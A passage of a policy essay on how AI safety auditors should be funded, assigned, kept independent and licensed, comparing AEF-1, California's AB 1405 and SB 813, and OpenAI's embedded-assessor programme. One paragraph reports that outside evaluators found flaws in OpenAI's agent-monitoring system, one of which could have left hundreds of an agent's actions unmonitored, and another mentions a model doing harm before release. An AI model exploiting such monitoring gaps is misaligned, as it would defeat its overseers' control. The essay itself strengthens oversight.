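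Some parts of the package would carry over to AI better than others. Re-checks need something that a second person can measure. A second evaluator can rerun a test of a model's hacking ability, although honest teams can differ by several points, as the government institutes found in their joint exercises. There is no similar measurement for checking a judgement that a remaining risk is acceptable. Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors. If 40 firms could do the work, a developer would have a 1 in 40 chance of drawing the same one next year. With four firms, the chance would be 1 in 4, and each firm would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

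The largest difference is in the access auditors need. An auditor in Gujarat needed to reach a chimney or a drain, whereas an AI auditor needs internal models, training records and frank conversations with employees, all of which a developer can limit without refusing entry. Paying every AI auditor in the country from a central fund could therefore leave the pressure that Saurous described almost unchanged.

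AI evaluators may also be more honest to begin with than the Gujarat auditors were, because other researchers read their work and their reputations depend on it, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on them. The most important finding for AI is that state approval hadn't kept the Gujarat auditors honest, since the same approved auditors gave different answers when their incentives changed.

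### Who should pay

Developers will probably pay for most outside audits at first, because that needs no new institution. The company that creates the risk bears the cost and can look for the specialist it needs. Under California's new registration law, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. But the developer also decides whom to hire next time. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 crash, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. A multi-year contract that the developer can't cancel early would weaken the threat of losing the work, though only until the last year.

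Siegel-Singh would have companies and governments pay evaluators through a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund and notes that philanthropy, which has filled the gap so far, is unpredictable and too small. With a pool, no single developer can punish an auditor by withholding its fee. The sums are also modest, since yearly AAL-2 audits of the six companies that signed the White House pledge, at $1 million or more each, might cost $6 million in all.

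Who would control the pool matters more. Under the Tech Policy Press proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, would convene its founding members to provide the first money. An auditor that had upset one developer could then have to ask a committee of developers for its next grant. A compulsory levy with an independent board would avoid this and stop companies from leaving the cost to their competitors.

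Having the state assign auditors comes closest to the Gujarat design. In November 2026 a four-person panel appointed by Governor Newsom recommended that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire them. Developers could still pay for the evaluations, but they couldn't choose or drop their auditors. The panel also wants the state to license auditors and to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. Officials would need to know which auditor suits which job, because a pure lottery could send a bioweapons specialist to examine a model's cyber defences. They could draw at random among auditors with the right speciality, but some specialities may have only one or two auditors.

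A publicly funded auditor has no paying client, and government institutes already work this way. But governments struggle to hire specialists, and an institute can lose its budget after an election. A government that promotes its AI industry or buys from it has interests of its own. Taxpayers would also be paying to check risks that private companies create.

Unlike a fund, a government can make access a legal duty. In the European Union, draft rules under the AI Act would give the European Commission access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer's own employees have. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, supports the draft, partly because it would reduce the risk of long court fights over the Commission's powers. An evaluator working under such rules would not have to worry about being invited back. For private auditors, the most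 promising combination is probably a levy on developers, assignment by an agency, and a legal right of access. If a government can manage only one of the three, access looks best for nonprofit evaluators and assignment for commercial firms.

### Rules that auditors have written for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes the AEF-1 standard. Two of its conditions are that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators fill in a checklist and publish it with their report. METR and Transluce use the standard.

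*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the checklist for gaps. One question is whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, and so can one waiting for a job offer from it. Scientific journals normally ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

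Checklist answers have already left out relevant ties between evaluators and the companies they assess. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer on simultaneous employment was "No", although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A former OpenAI employee also worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention it. METR did not hide the job talks, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own published disclosures. But a reader who relied on the checklist answer would have missed the conflict.

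AEF-1 also doesn't bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose the competitor's shares. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Anthropic may no longer hold the stake. Still, readers of a Goodfire report on OpenAI should know about the investment.

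One might expect these gaps when evaluators write their own standard. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce. Evaluators know best where developers interfere, so it makes sense for them to draft the rules on access. But they are less well placed to decide which of their own job moves count as conflicts, so the rules on conflicts would be more credible if people outside the field wrote them.

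### The open letter and California's law

In September 2026 the forum published an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies, and more than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed it. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as the heads of several auditing organisations that would gain if developers adopted its terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

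- Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make any reward depend on the findings.
- Each company takes in several evaluation organisations and lets them publish where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can ask for redactions only for a limited time and on limited grounds, such as security or customers' privacy.
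- The company doesn't retaliate against unwelcome findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The letter allows developers to pay for evaluations, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It focuses mostly on access and publication, which suits the problem Saurous described. It isn't enforced, so a company that ignores it risks only criticism.

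California has gone further with AB 1405, which will require auditors to register and follow conflict-of-interest rules from 2029. Governor Newsom has since ordered the registry to open in 2027. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) prohibits an audit if the auditor has any financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it materially designed or operated for the developer. Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer while taking part in its audit.

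The law also bars an auditing firm from assigning a person to audit a developer if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked there with material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI's alignment team in March 2027. She can't audit OpenAI's alignment work until March 2028, but she could immediately audit OpenAI's data centre security or Google's alignment work. The 12-month rule doesn't cover any OpenAI shares she still has, so someone would have to decide whether they impair her independence.

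Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited developer for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that ban. Under the final law, an auditor can deliver a favourable report and start job talks with the developer days later. This possibility supports Brundage and colleagues' recommendation of cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. However, a longer ban would make audit work less attractive to researchers who hope to work at a leading developer one day.

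| Situation | AEF-1 | Open letter | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer controls the auditor | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A rival developer controls the auditor | Not expressly barred; the auditor discloses the rival's shares | Not allowed | Not allowed if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| An evaluator discusses a job with the developer during the audit | General duty to disclose conflicts, but no specific question | Disclose and mitigate | Not allowed |
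| An evaluator left the developer six months ago | General duty to disclose conflicts, but no specific question | Disclose and mitigate | Not allowed if the person worked on the subject of the audit |

AB 1405 is stricter than AEF-1 on individuals, but it applies to fewer audits. It covers only those that assess controls or processes "necessary for compliance with state law", so a voluntary assessment of a model's alignment probably falls outside it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, firms that want California's higher status of independent verification organization must also report each year any funding sources that bear on their independence.

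Auditors may find it hard to keep checking separate from advising. The law requires them to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency they find. If the developer adopts the fix, the auditor will be checking its own suggestion a year later. That is legal as long as the auditor didn't materially design the fix, but a detailed recommendation can come close to designing it.

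### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI had already tried something similar that summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not reveal what it had redacted.

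The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November gives METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire more than that, but much less than an employee has. The terms differ between assessors, and Transluce has published the clearest account of its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under those terms, its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw written reasoning and see selected internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

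Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. Transluce will tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

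OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team can speak to. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio reported. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI also agreed that METR would set its own priorities within one large training run.

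Goodfire's role is different, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to debug training and improve their models. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but if Goodfire later vouched for the same models, it would be judging the results of its own advice. Zvi also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

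Critics mostly agree about what the assessments lack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Zvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to back out of quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, so he may have a grievance, but he also knows from the inside how the company handles outside evaluators. The firings could make other employees more cautious with an assessor, whatever access the contract allows.

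OpenAI replies that it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models and expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. Some restrictions are understandable, because a company that lets outsiders read its source code needs to know who they are, and AI companies worry that an evaluator could take secrets to a competitor.

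The pilot clearly falls short of the promise, doing reasonably well against the open letter on disclosure of terms but poorly on access. The restriction on internal-only models is probably the most serious for the public, because the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. The most valuable concession is the right to report refusals, which makes hidden limits visible and which the researchers in the summer pilot didn't have. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as essential. Outsiders had less information in 2025, when OpenAI said in its response to the Future of Life Institute's survey that it reported outside testers' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant" (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

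Anthropic and Google have chosen other arrangements. Anthropic's embedded evaluators come from Accenture under the five-year partnership, so they can stay for years rather than weeks. But a partner that expects to invest $1 billion alongside the developer has a lot to lose from a falling-out, and the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition against other significant business. Google DeepMind has piloted a system in which, its researchers say in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This prevents the developer from preparing its model for the test. It doesn't help an auditor who needs to interview employees or read decision records, so it would complement an embedded team rather than replace one.

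### When the experts used to work for the developers

A strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude many of the people who know the most about frontier models. People learn how these models are trained mainly by working at the few companies that build them, and many leave with shares. Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing nonprofit AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few outside organisations can do rigorous assessments.

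Excluding former insiders from an audit team can leave the public aware of fewer serious flaws. The public learns of a flaw only if the auditor both finds and reports it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team of former insiders finds 80% of serious flaws but reports only 70% of those it finds, so the public learns of 56%. A team with no ties to the industry reports everything it finds but finds only 40%, so the public learns of 40%. In this example, exclusion would help only if the insiders withheld more than half of what they found.

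The calculation leaves out trust, though. Outsiders can't observe the 70%, and a developer's critics may assume it is much lower. Even an accurate audit is of little use if nobody believes it.

Disclosure is the mildest remedy, since it takes little effort and excludes no auditors. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for evaluation reports that includes how the auditor was selected, how it is paid and what conflicts of interest it has. But disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers guessed too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't correct for it enough. Professional auditors may behave better than advisers in a laboratory game,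 but readers still can't work out how much to discount a report from a line about conflicts at the end.

Two American heart associations take a middle way. Their rules let an expert with ties to a company with a relevant product discuss a treatment guideline, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. In an AI audit, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how the training logs work, suggest where failures are likely, and build the tests. She would not decide which findings go into the report, negotiate redactions, or sign it. The team would list every suspected problem, and the signatory would see the whole list, so nobody could drop one unnoticed. If this raised the share of findings that insiders report from 70% to 90%, the public would hear about 72% of the flaws in the example.

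Limited roles don't suit every conflict of interest. An evaluator who is negotiating a job with the developer can postpone the talks until the audit is over or leave the team, and AB 1405 is right to insist on this. Someone whose savings are in the developer's stock should sell it or stay off the audit, particularly shortly before the company lists on the stock market, when a bad report could cost them a great deal of money. If the company is private, the shares may be impossible to sell, which leaves only staying off. Past employment without shares is the weakest reason for exclusion, since the financial tie has ended and the audit needs the person's knowledge. A year away from the subject, followed by disclosure, seems enough.

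Small evaluators will find even these rules hard to follow. If two people in a team of six recently worked for the developer and a third hopes to, the rules exclude half the team. In that case, two auditors with different ties could examine the same evidence separately, for example one with several former OpenAI staff and one with several former Anthropic staff. If both found the same flaw in an OpenAI model, the finding would be hard to attribute to loyalty to OpenAI or rivalry with it. Both could still share assumptions common in the industry, such as that a certain kind of failure is too unlikely to test for, which an auditor from outside the industry would be more likely to question.

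## How hard it should be to become an auditor

Each requirement a state sets for auditors, such as a conflict-of-interest rule, an exam or a fee, keeps out some people who can't do the job, but it also turns away some who would have done it well.

When incompetent auditors enter the field, the public is exposed to the flaws they miss. Careful auditors have to compete on price with people who do less work, and a developer that wants to know whether its safeguards are effective may get a worthless answer and act on it. When strict entry requirements keep out competent auditors, those auditors lose work, developers pay more and wait longer, and the public gets fewer audits from a smaller group of people who tend to think alike.

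Officials notice the mistake of approving a bad auditor far more than the mistake of rejecting a good one. If a state-approved auditor passes a system that later causes a disaster, journalists will ask who approved the auditor, but nobody will write about the flaw that a rejected applicant would have found. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to make the requirements too strict. Deadlines encourage leniency, since a state that makes audits compulsory from a certain date needs somebody to carry them out.

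### A hundred applicants

Suppose 100 organisations apply to become auditors and 30 of them are competent. The state could register everyone, require a long record of similar audits, or set a skill test. Suppose also that the record requirement would admit 40% of the competent applicants and 5% of the incompetent ones, while the test would admit 80% of the competent and 10% of the incompetent.

| Entry rule | Able auditors admitted | Unable auditors admitted | Share who are able |
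|---|---|---|---|
| Open registration | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Long record | 12 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Skill test | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| Long record and skill test | 9.6 | 0.35 | 96% |

The record rule rejects 84 or 85 applicants and the test rejects 69, but a buyer who picks from either list has the same chance of getting an able auditor. The test also supplies twice as many able auditors.

The shares match because each rule is eight times as likely to admit an able applicant as an unable one. If a fraction a of the applicants is able, and a rule admits a fraction t of the able applicants and a fraction f of the unable ones, the able share of those admitted is a·t / (a·t + (1−a)·f). Halving both t and f leaves that share unchanged. A rule can therefore reject nearly everyone without making its list more trustworthy.

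Let V be the benefit of one more able auditor at work and U the harm from one more unable one. The record rule has a net benefit of 12V − 3.5U. The test has exactly twice that, 24V − 7U, so it is better whenever the record rule does more good than harm. Open registration has a net benefit of 30V − 70U, which is higher than the test's only if V is more than 10.5 times U. That could be true if everyone used the register only to find auditors and checked each one for themselves.

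These calculations leave out the cost of the test and assume there is work for everyone admitted. There may not be enough work auditing the largest developers. If a law made each of the six companies that signed the White House pledge buy two audits a year, four teams that could each do three a year would be enough, so a strict bar need not cause a shortage. But with only four teams, an agency would be reluctant to remove any of them, and each developer would soon know them all well. Audits of hiring tools, chatbots and medical systems would need far more auditors.

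The result also depends on who applies. If only 10 of the 100 applicants were able, the same test would admit more unable auditors (9) than able ones (8). Compulsory audits could lower the share of able applicants by attracting firms that hope for easy fees, so an agency should expect to need a harder test once audits are mandatory.

Pass rates of 80% and 10% are plausible for a reasonably long test on cases with known answers. Requiring a record of past audits turns away more of the able applicants, because some of them have never found a developer willing to give them access. If a state requires past audits of frontier models, it lets the companies that develop them choose who can audit them.

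Agencies will still be tempted to require a track record, because an official can read a list of past clients in ten minutes, while a skill test needs secret cases, referees and computing power.

### Leland's model of minimum standards

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) builds on Akerlof's argument about used cars to show when a minimum standard helps a market. Sellers differ in quality, q. Better sellers could earn more elsewhere, so a seller stays only if the price is at least R(q), the income it gives up by staying. Buyers can't tell sellers apart, so the price, p, depends on the average quality on offer and the number of sellers. If the law bars everyone below quality L, the remaining sellers range from L up to some quality H. The market settles at p = R(H), where the best remaining seller earns just enough to stay.

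A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of setting a minimum quality for auditors. Auditors' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. An auditor of quality q could earn q million dollars elsewhere, and its audit is worth 1.5q million to a buyer, so every audit is worth more than it costs. With no minimum, buyers expect an average quality of 0.5 and offer $750,000. Auditors above 0.75 leave, which lowers the average to 0.375 and the offer to about $560,000. More auditors then leave, and this continues until none remain. A minimum of one third excludes a third of the auditors and raises the average quality of the rest to two thirds. Buyers then pay $1 million, which is enough to keep even the best auditor.

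Raising the bar further only does harm in this example. A bar of 0.6 attracts no more of the better auditors, because they are all working already, and it shuts out auditors whose work was worth more than it cost, so the total gain from auditing falls by 28%.

An auditor of quality 0.9 would nevertheless vote for the higher bar. With the bar at one third, it earns $1 million and gives up $900,000, so it is $100,000 ahead. With the bar at 0.6, it earns $1.2 million and is $300,000 ahead. It would keep voting for a higher bar until the bar reached its own quality. In Leland's full model, the price also rises as sellers become scarce, which gives the auditor another reason to want a higher bar. Leland found that a profession setting its own standard could set it too low or too high, but he thought too high was the more likely mistake.

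In the model, a standard is most likely to help when buyers are sensitive to quality, when demand hardly falls as the price rises, when good work costs little more to supply than bad work, and when buyers place little value on bad work. AI safety audits fit most of this description. A developer that must buy an audit by law will buy one at almost any price, and an audit that misses a dangerous flaw may be worse than none because people stop looking for the flaw. But a good audit costs much more to supply than a bad one, since few people can test a frontier model well and AI companies pay them a great deal.

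Leland's model also assumes that whoever sets the entry standard can observe quality. A state agency relies on proxies, such as degrees and years of experience. If these are poor guides to skill, the standard still reduces the supply of auditors but does little for quality. On the other hand, the model assumes that all buyers want good work, while some developers will only want to pass their audits. With such buyers, an open market could do worse than the model predicts, which strengthens the case for some kind of entry standard.

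California's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), SB 813, lists auditors and existing IVOs among those the state should consult about the criteria for new ones. The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These people can recognize a skilled auditor, but many of them would gain or lose from stricter criteria. The agency should take their advice on which skills matter and decide for itself how much skill to require.

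### What licensing has done in other occupations

The Obama White House's *Occupational Licensing* (2015) reviewed 12 studies of licensing and quality, and only two linked stricter licensing to better work. The evidence that licensing raises prices was clearer, with estimated increases of 3% to 16%.

Accountancy is the closest case to AI auditing. At different times, American states raised the education required for an accountant's licence to 150 credit hours, roughly a fifth year of university. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022), John Barrios compared accountants who qualified under the new rule with the rest. Fewer candidates, both strong and weak, entered the profession. Accountants who had done the extra year were no better by Barrios's measures, which included their later careers and the quality of their writing.

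Exams can also fail to raise quality. In *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (2008), Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan found that compulsory tests for American teachers were associated with higher pay but not with better-qualified teachers, judging by their educational background. An exam that tests what candidates know may deter good people without showing who can do the job.

Midwifery is the best counterexample. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) studied American states and cities that began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that licensing cut maternal deaths by around 7%. Many midwives of the time had little formal training, so even a modest requirement could make a difference.

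The disappointing results come partly from services that customers can judge for themselves. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied a website for hiring tradespeople to do home repairs. Customers considered prices and reviews but mostly ignored licences, and stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction. Customers could already use reviews to judge quality, whereas buyers of AI audits have no such reviews.

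In that respect, an AI audit is more like a birth in 1920 than a kitchen repair. But the states that licensed midwives had some idea of what made births safer, and could count the deaths afterwards. Regulators of AI auditors have much weaker evidence about what makes audits better and about their results. Overall, the research supports modest entry requirements tied to skills that matter for the work, but gives little support to requiring more years of study or experience to raise quality.

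### Who may audit under current laws and proposals

| Rule | Status | Who may do the audits it covers | Who judges skill beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from January 2029 | Anyone on the register | Nobody |
| California, SB 813 | Law; criteria due by May 2027 | Anyone the state designates as an IVO, but no developer has to hire one | State agency |
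| California panel | Recommendation, November 2026 | Licensed IVOs | State |
| Illinois | Law; audits compulsory from January 2028 | Outside parties with "demonstrated competence" | The developer, when it hires |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed IVOs | Federal centre |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026 | Evaluators without a licence | No licensing body |
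| EU code of practice | Voluntary code, 2025 | "Adequately qualified" evaluators | The developer |

Under AB 1405, whose text CalMatters hosts, a firm that had never tested a model could truthfully complete the form to join California's register. The firm gives its name, its contact details, the state laws under which it audits, any certificates it holds, and a description of itself in up to 500 words. It must also supply its operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, but it can redact trade secrets. It then pays an annual fee, which is capped at the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

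The law requires the people on each audit to have the necessary skills between them, but it doesn't require the agency to check this before the first audit. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The basis for an auditor's accuracy claims is the most useful item in the file, because a rival or a journalist can read it and ask for the evidence.

The governor's order of 18 September, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), sets 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for the register to open. Summaries of the law disagree about when the register opens, and Mondaq's gives both dates. The ban on unregistered audits still starts on 1 January 2029, so auditors can work without registering for the first 13 months that the register is open.

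IVO status should be harder to get. Under SB 813, applicants must submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency check their claims. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, manages its conflicts of interest, and employs or "otherwise" engages people with enough technical expertise. That wording helps small applicants, who could bring in a specialist for each skill they lack. The agency must also review its criteria regularly. No developer has to hire an IVO.

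SB 813 neither requires nor rules out a test on known cases. The officials writing the criteria could add one, although they would have little time to build secret cases before May 2027. They could announce the test that month, let applicants practise on published models with planted flaws, and start counting the results a year later.

The November recommendations would turn this optional status into a licence. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would translate state safety standards into test procedures, assess the largest developers continuously, and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters reported that legislators, who return to Sacramento on 7 December, would have to pass a new law first.

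The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that, under the draft federal Great American AI Act, the centre that licenses IVOs would also set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. How hard it is to become an IVO would therefore depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

Illinois does not license or register AI auditors, but it tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Their reports must describe the method and list everyone who took part in the audit. Outsiders can therefore examine an auditor's competence after the audit, but only the developer hiring the auditor judges it beforehand.

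The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) defines "adequately qualified" evaluators as those who have expertise in the risk they are testing for, have skill and experience in testing models, maintain proper information security, and agree to protect confidential information. Developers decide for themselves who meets this definition. A developer that searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without an outside evaluation, as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account. A strict reading of "qualified" could therefore favour the developer, since it could avoid outside evaluation by rejecting every applicant.

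Anthropic has supported both approaches. Its June 2026 policy framework suggested "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators". The draft bill it circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, required no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The two positions can be reconciled, because under the June framework developers would engage a qualified evaluator within six months of a law's passage, and no licensing office could be ready by then. But a developer also has an interest in rules that let it choose its own evaluator. Starting without licences would be easier to defend if the law set a date for licensing to begin.

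### Accreditation, licensed competition or public auditors

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 partly because it did not build on established credentials. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they wanted auditors to hold appropriate certification, face legal consequences for misconduct, owe a duty of confidentiality, and follow clear standards that courts and the public could use to judge their reports.

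Strict credentials could win auditors better access. Auditors ask developers to show them unreleased models, source code and internal arguments. A developer can more reasonably agree if leaking this material would end an auditor's career than if the auditor is bound only by a contract, and it would have less excuse for refusing.

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, made the most detailed argument in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent two weeks before the bill became law. The Alliance said the bill did not require an IVO to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognised scheme, or independently validated methods. It argued that customers and courts would trust the state's label anyway, so California should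 build on international accreditation instead of creating its own label. It also warned that choosing auditors while methods are still unsettled could favour particular methods too early.

Part of this criticism is right. Legislators had just removed the provisions for state safety standards from the bill, so California will pick expert auditors before it has defined what their audits should establish. Of the four requirements the Alliance says are missing, the one for independently validated methods comes closest to measuring skill, and an able newcomer could meet it. Requiring experience and a record of comparable work would mostly favour organisations that developers have already hired. Accreditation doesn't yet cover tests for dangerous behaviour, so requiring it first would leave nobody eligible to do them. The Alliance also prefers companies' own impact assessments to outside audits,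 and an entry requirement that no auditor can meet would likewise leave companies to assess themselves.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark want the state to judge auditors by results. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments decide what outcomes AI regulation should achieve and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would monitor the regulators' performance and withdraw licences from those that fell short. Fathom's proposed marketplace has the same structure. Hadfield later sat on the California panel that recommended licensing. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to hire a regulator under the proposal.

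Under this plan, an applicant's age, degrees and client list don't matter if its methods work. A small team with a better way of finding hidden flaws could win a licence and take business from a famous firm, which gives all auditors a reason to improve. The plan also spares officials from writing technical rules that would soon be out of date.

Hadfield and Clark's proposal depends on outcomes that the government can observe. A food safety regulator can count poisonings, but AI catastrophes are too rare to serve as a measure, and companies that can choose their regulator drift towards the most lenient one. The government would need earlier measures, such as results on planted flaws, repeat checks of finished audits, and the number of serious incidents in systems that the regulator had approved. Otherwise it would be judging licensed auditors on luck. If good measures are available, this plan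 is the most attractive one for newcomers.

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out who should check which parts of advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could review company governance and security, and run tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

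Their reasons are the severity of the risk, the sensitivity of the information, and the cost of verifying developers' claims. If a test could reveal how to make a pathogen more dangerous, each additional organisation that runs it could leak the method, so competition among auditors does little good there. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff, comparable to nuclear safety, and governments already struggle to hire specialists. A public institute can also hire the wrong people, so its testers should face the same cases with known answers as private testers.

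These positions conflict less if each is applied to a different kind of claim. Accreditation suits compliance checks. Licensed competition suits tests of a model's abilities, because auditors can be licensed based on their results on known cases. The case for using public bodies is strongest where the test itself is dangerous. A single licence for all AI auditors would be either too lax for weapons-related tests or too strict for reviews of company records.

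### Between open entry and a strict licence

**Tiers** let newcomers start with work where mistakes do less harm. California has two tiers, the register and IVO status, but it doesn't reserve any kind of audit for the upper one. Buyers may still insist on an IVO even for simple work, particularly because a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Lower-tier firms would then have little work while they waited to move up. To prevent that, a state could name the audits that lower-tier firms may do, such as limited assessments of less powerful models, and promote firms based on their results.

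**Provisional status** admits an auditor for a year or two while someone re-audits its early work. Suppose that re-auditing one report from each auditor who passed the skill test confirms 90% of the 24 able auditors and 30% of the 7 unable ones. That leaves about 22 able auditors and 2 unable ones, so the able share rises from 77% to 91% with little loss of able auditors.

Re-audits would be expensive. If each cost $300,000, the low end of the estimates for a limited frontier audit, 31 would cost $9.3 million. Re-checkers could reduce the cost by repeating only the two or three tests that the report's conclusion most depends on. To protect readers until an auditor is confirmed, its reports should state its provisional status on the first page, and a confirmed auditor should countersign any that concern catastrophic risk.

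**Permission for one kind of audit** suits small specialists best. A firm of penetration testers could qualify to judge whether a developer's hacking tests resemble real attacks, without learning to audit a board of directors. Because the subject is narrow, the agency could test the firm on fewer cases and set a high pass mark. The endorsements for specialities that Brundage and colleagues propose would work this way. Someone still has to combine the specialists' findings, so at least the lead auditor needs broader permission. The categories will also go out of date. An agency that listed "chatbots" in 2023 would have had to add "agents" soon afterwards.

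**Pairing newcomers with established firms** gives them a track record they can't otherwise get. The rules for certifying AI management systems already require auditors to train under a senior colleague. But a firm that trains its future competitors has the same motive to hold them back as the auditor in Leland's model, and could give them dull work or a poor reference. The newcomers may also pick up the firm's blind spots. An agency could reduce both problems by choosing the pairs itself and having the newcomer write a separate opinion before seeing the senior firm's.

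In financial auditing, France requires many companies to appoint two audit firms, which has helped firms outside the largest four stay in the market. Denmark dropped a similar rule in 2005. Cédric Lesage, Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel and Jaana Kettunen found in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (2017) that joint audits there had cost more without a measurable gain in quality. Pairing is therefore better as a way into the profession, for a newcomer's first few audits, than as a permanent rule. Developers would also have to let the extra auditors in, so a state that relies on pairing should stop them from refusing a newcomer except on stated grounds such as security.

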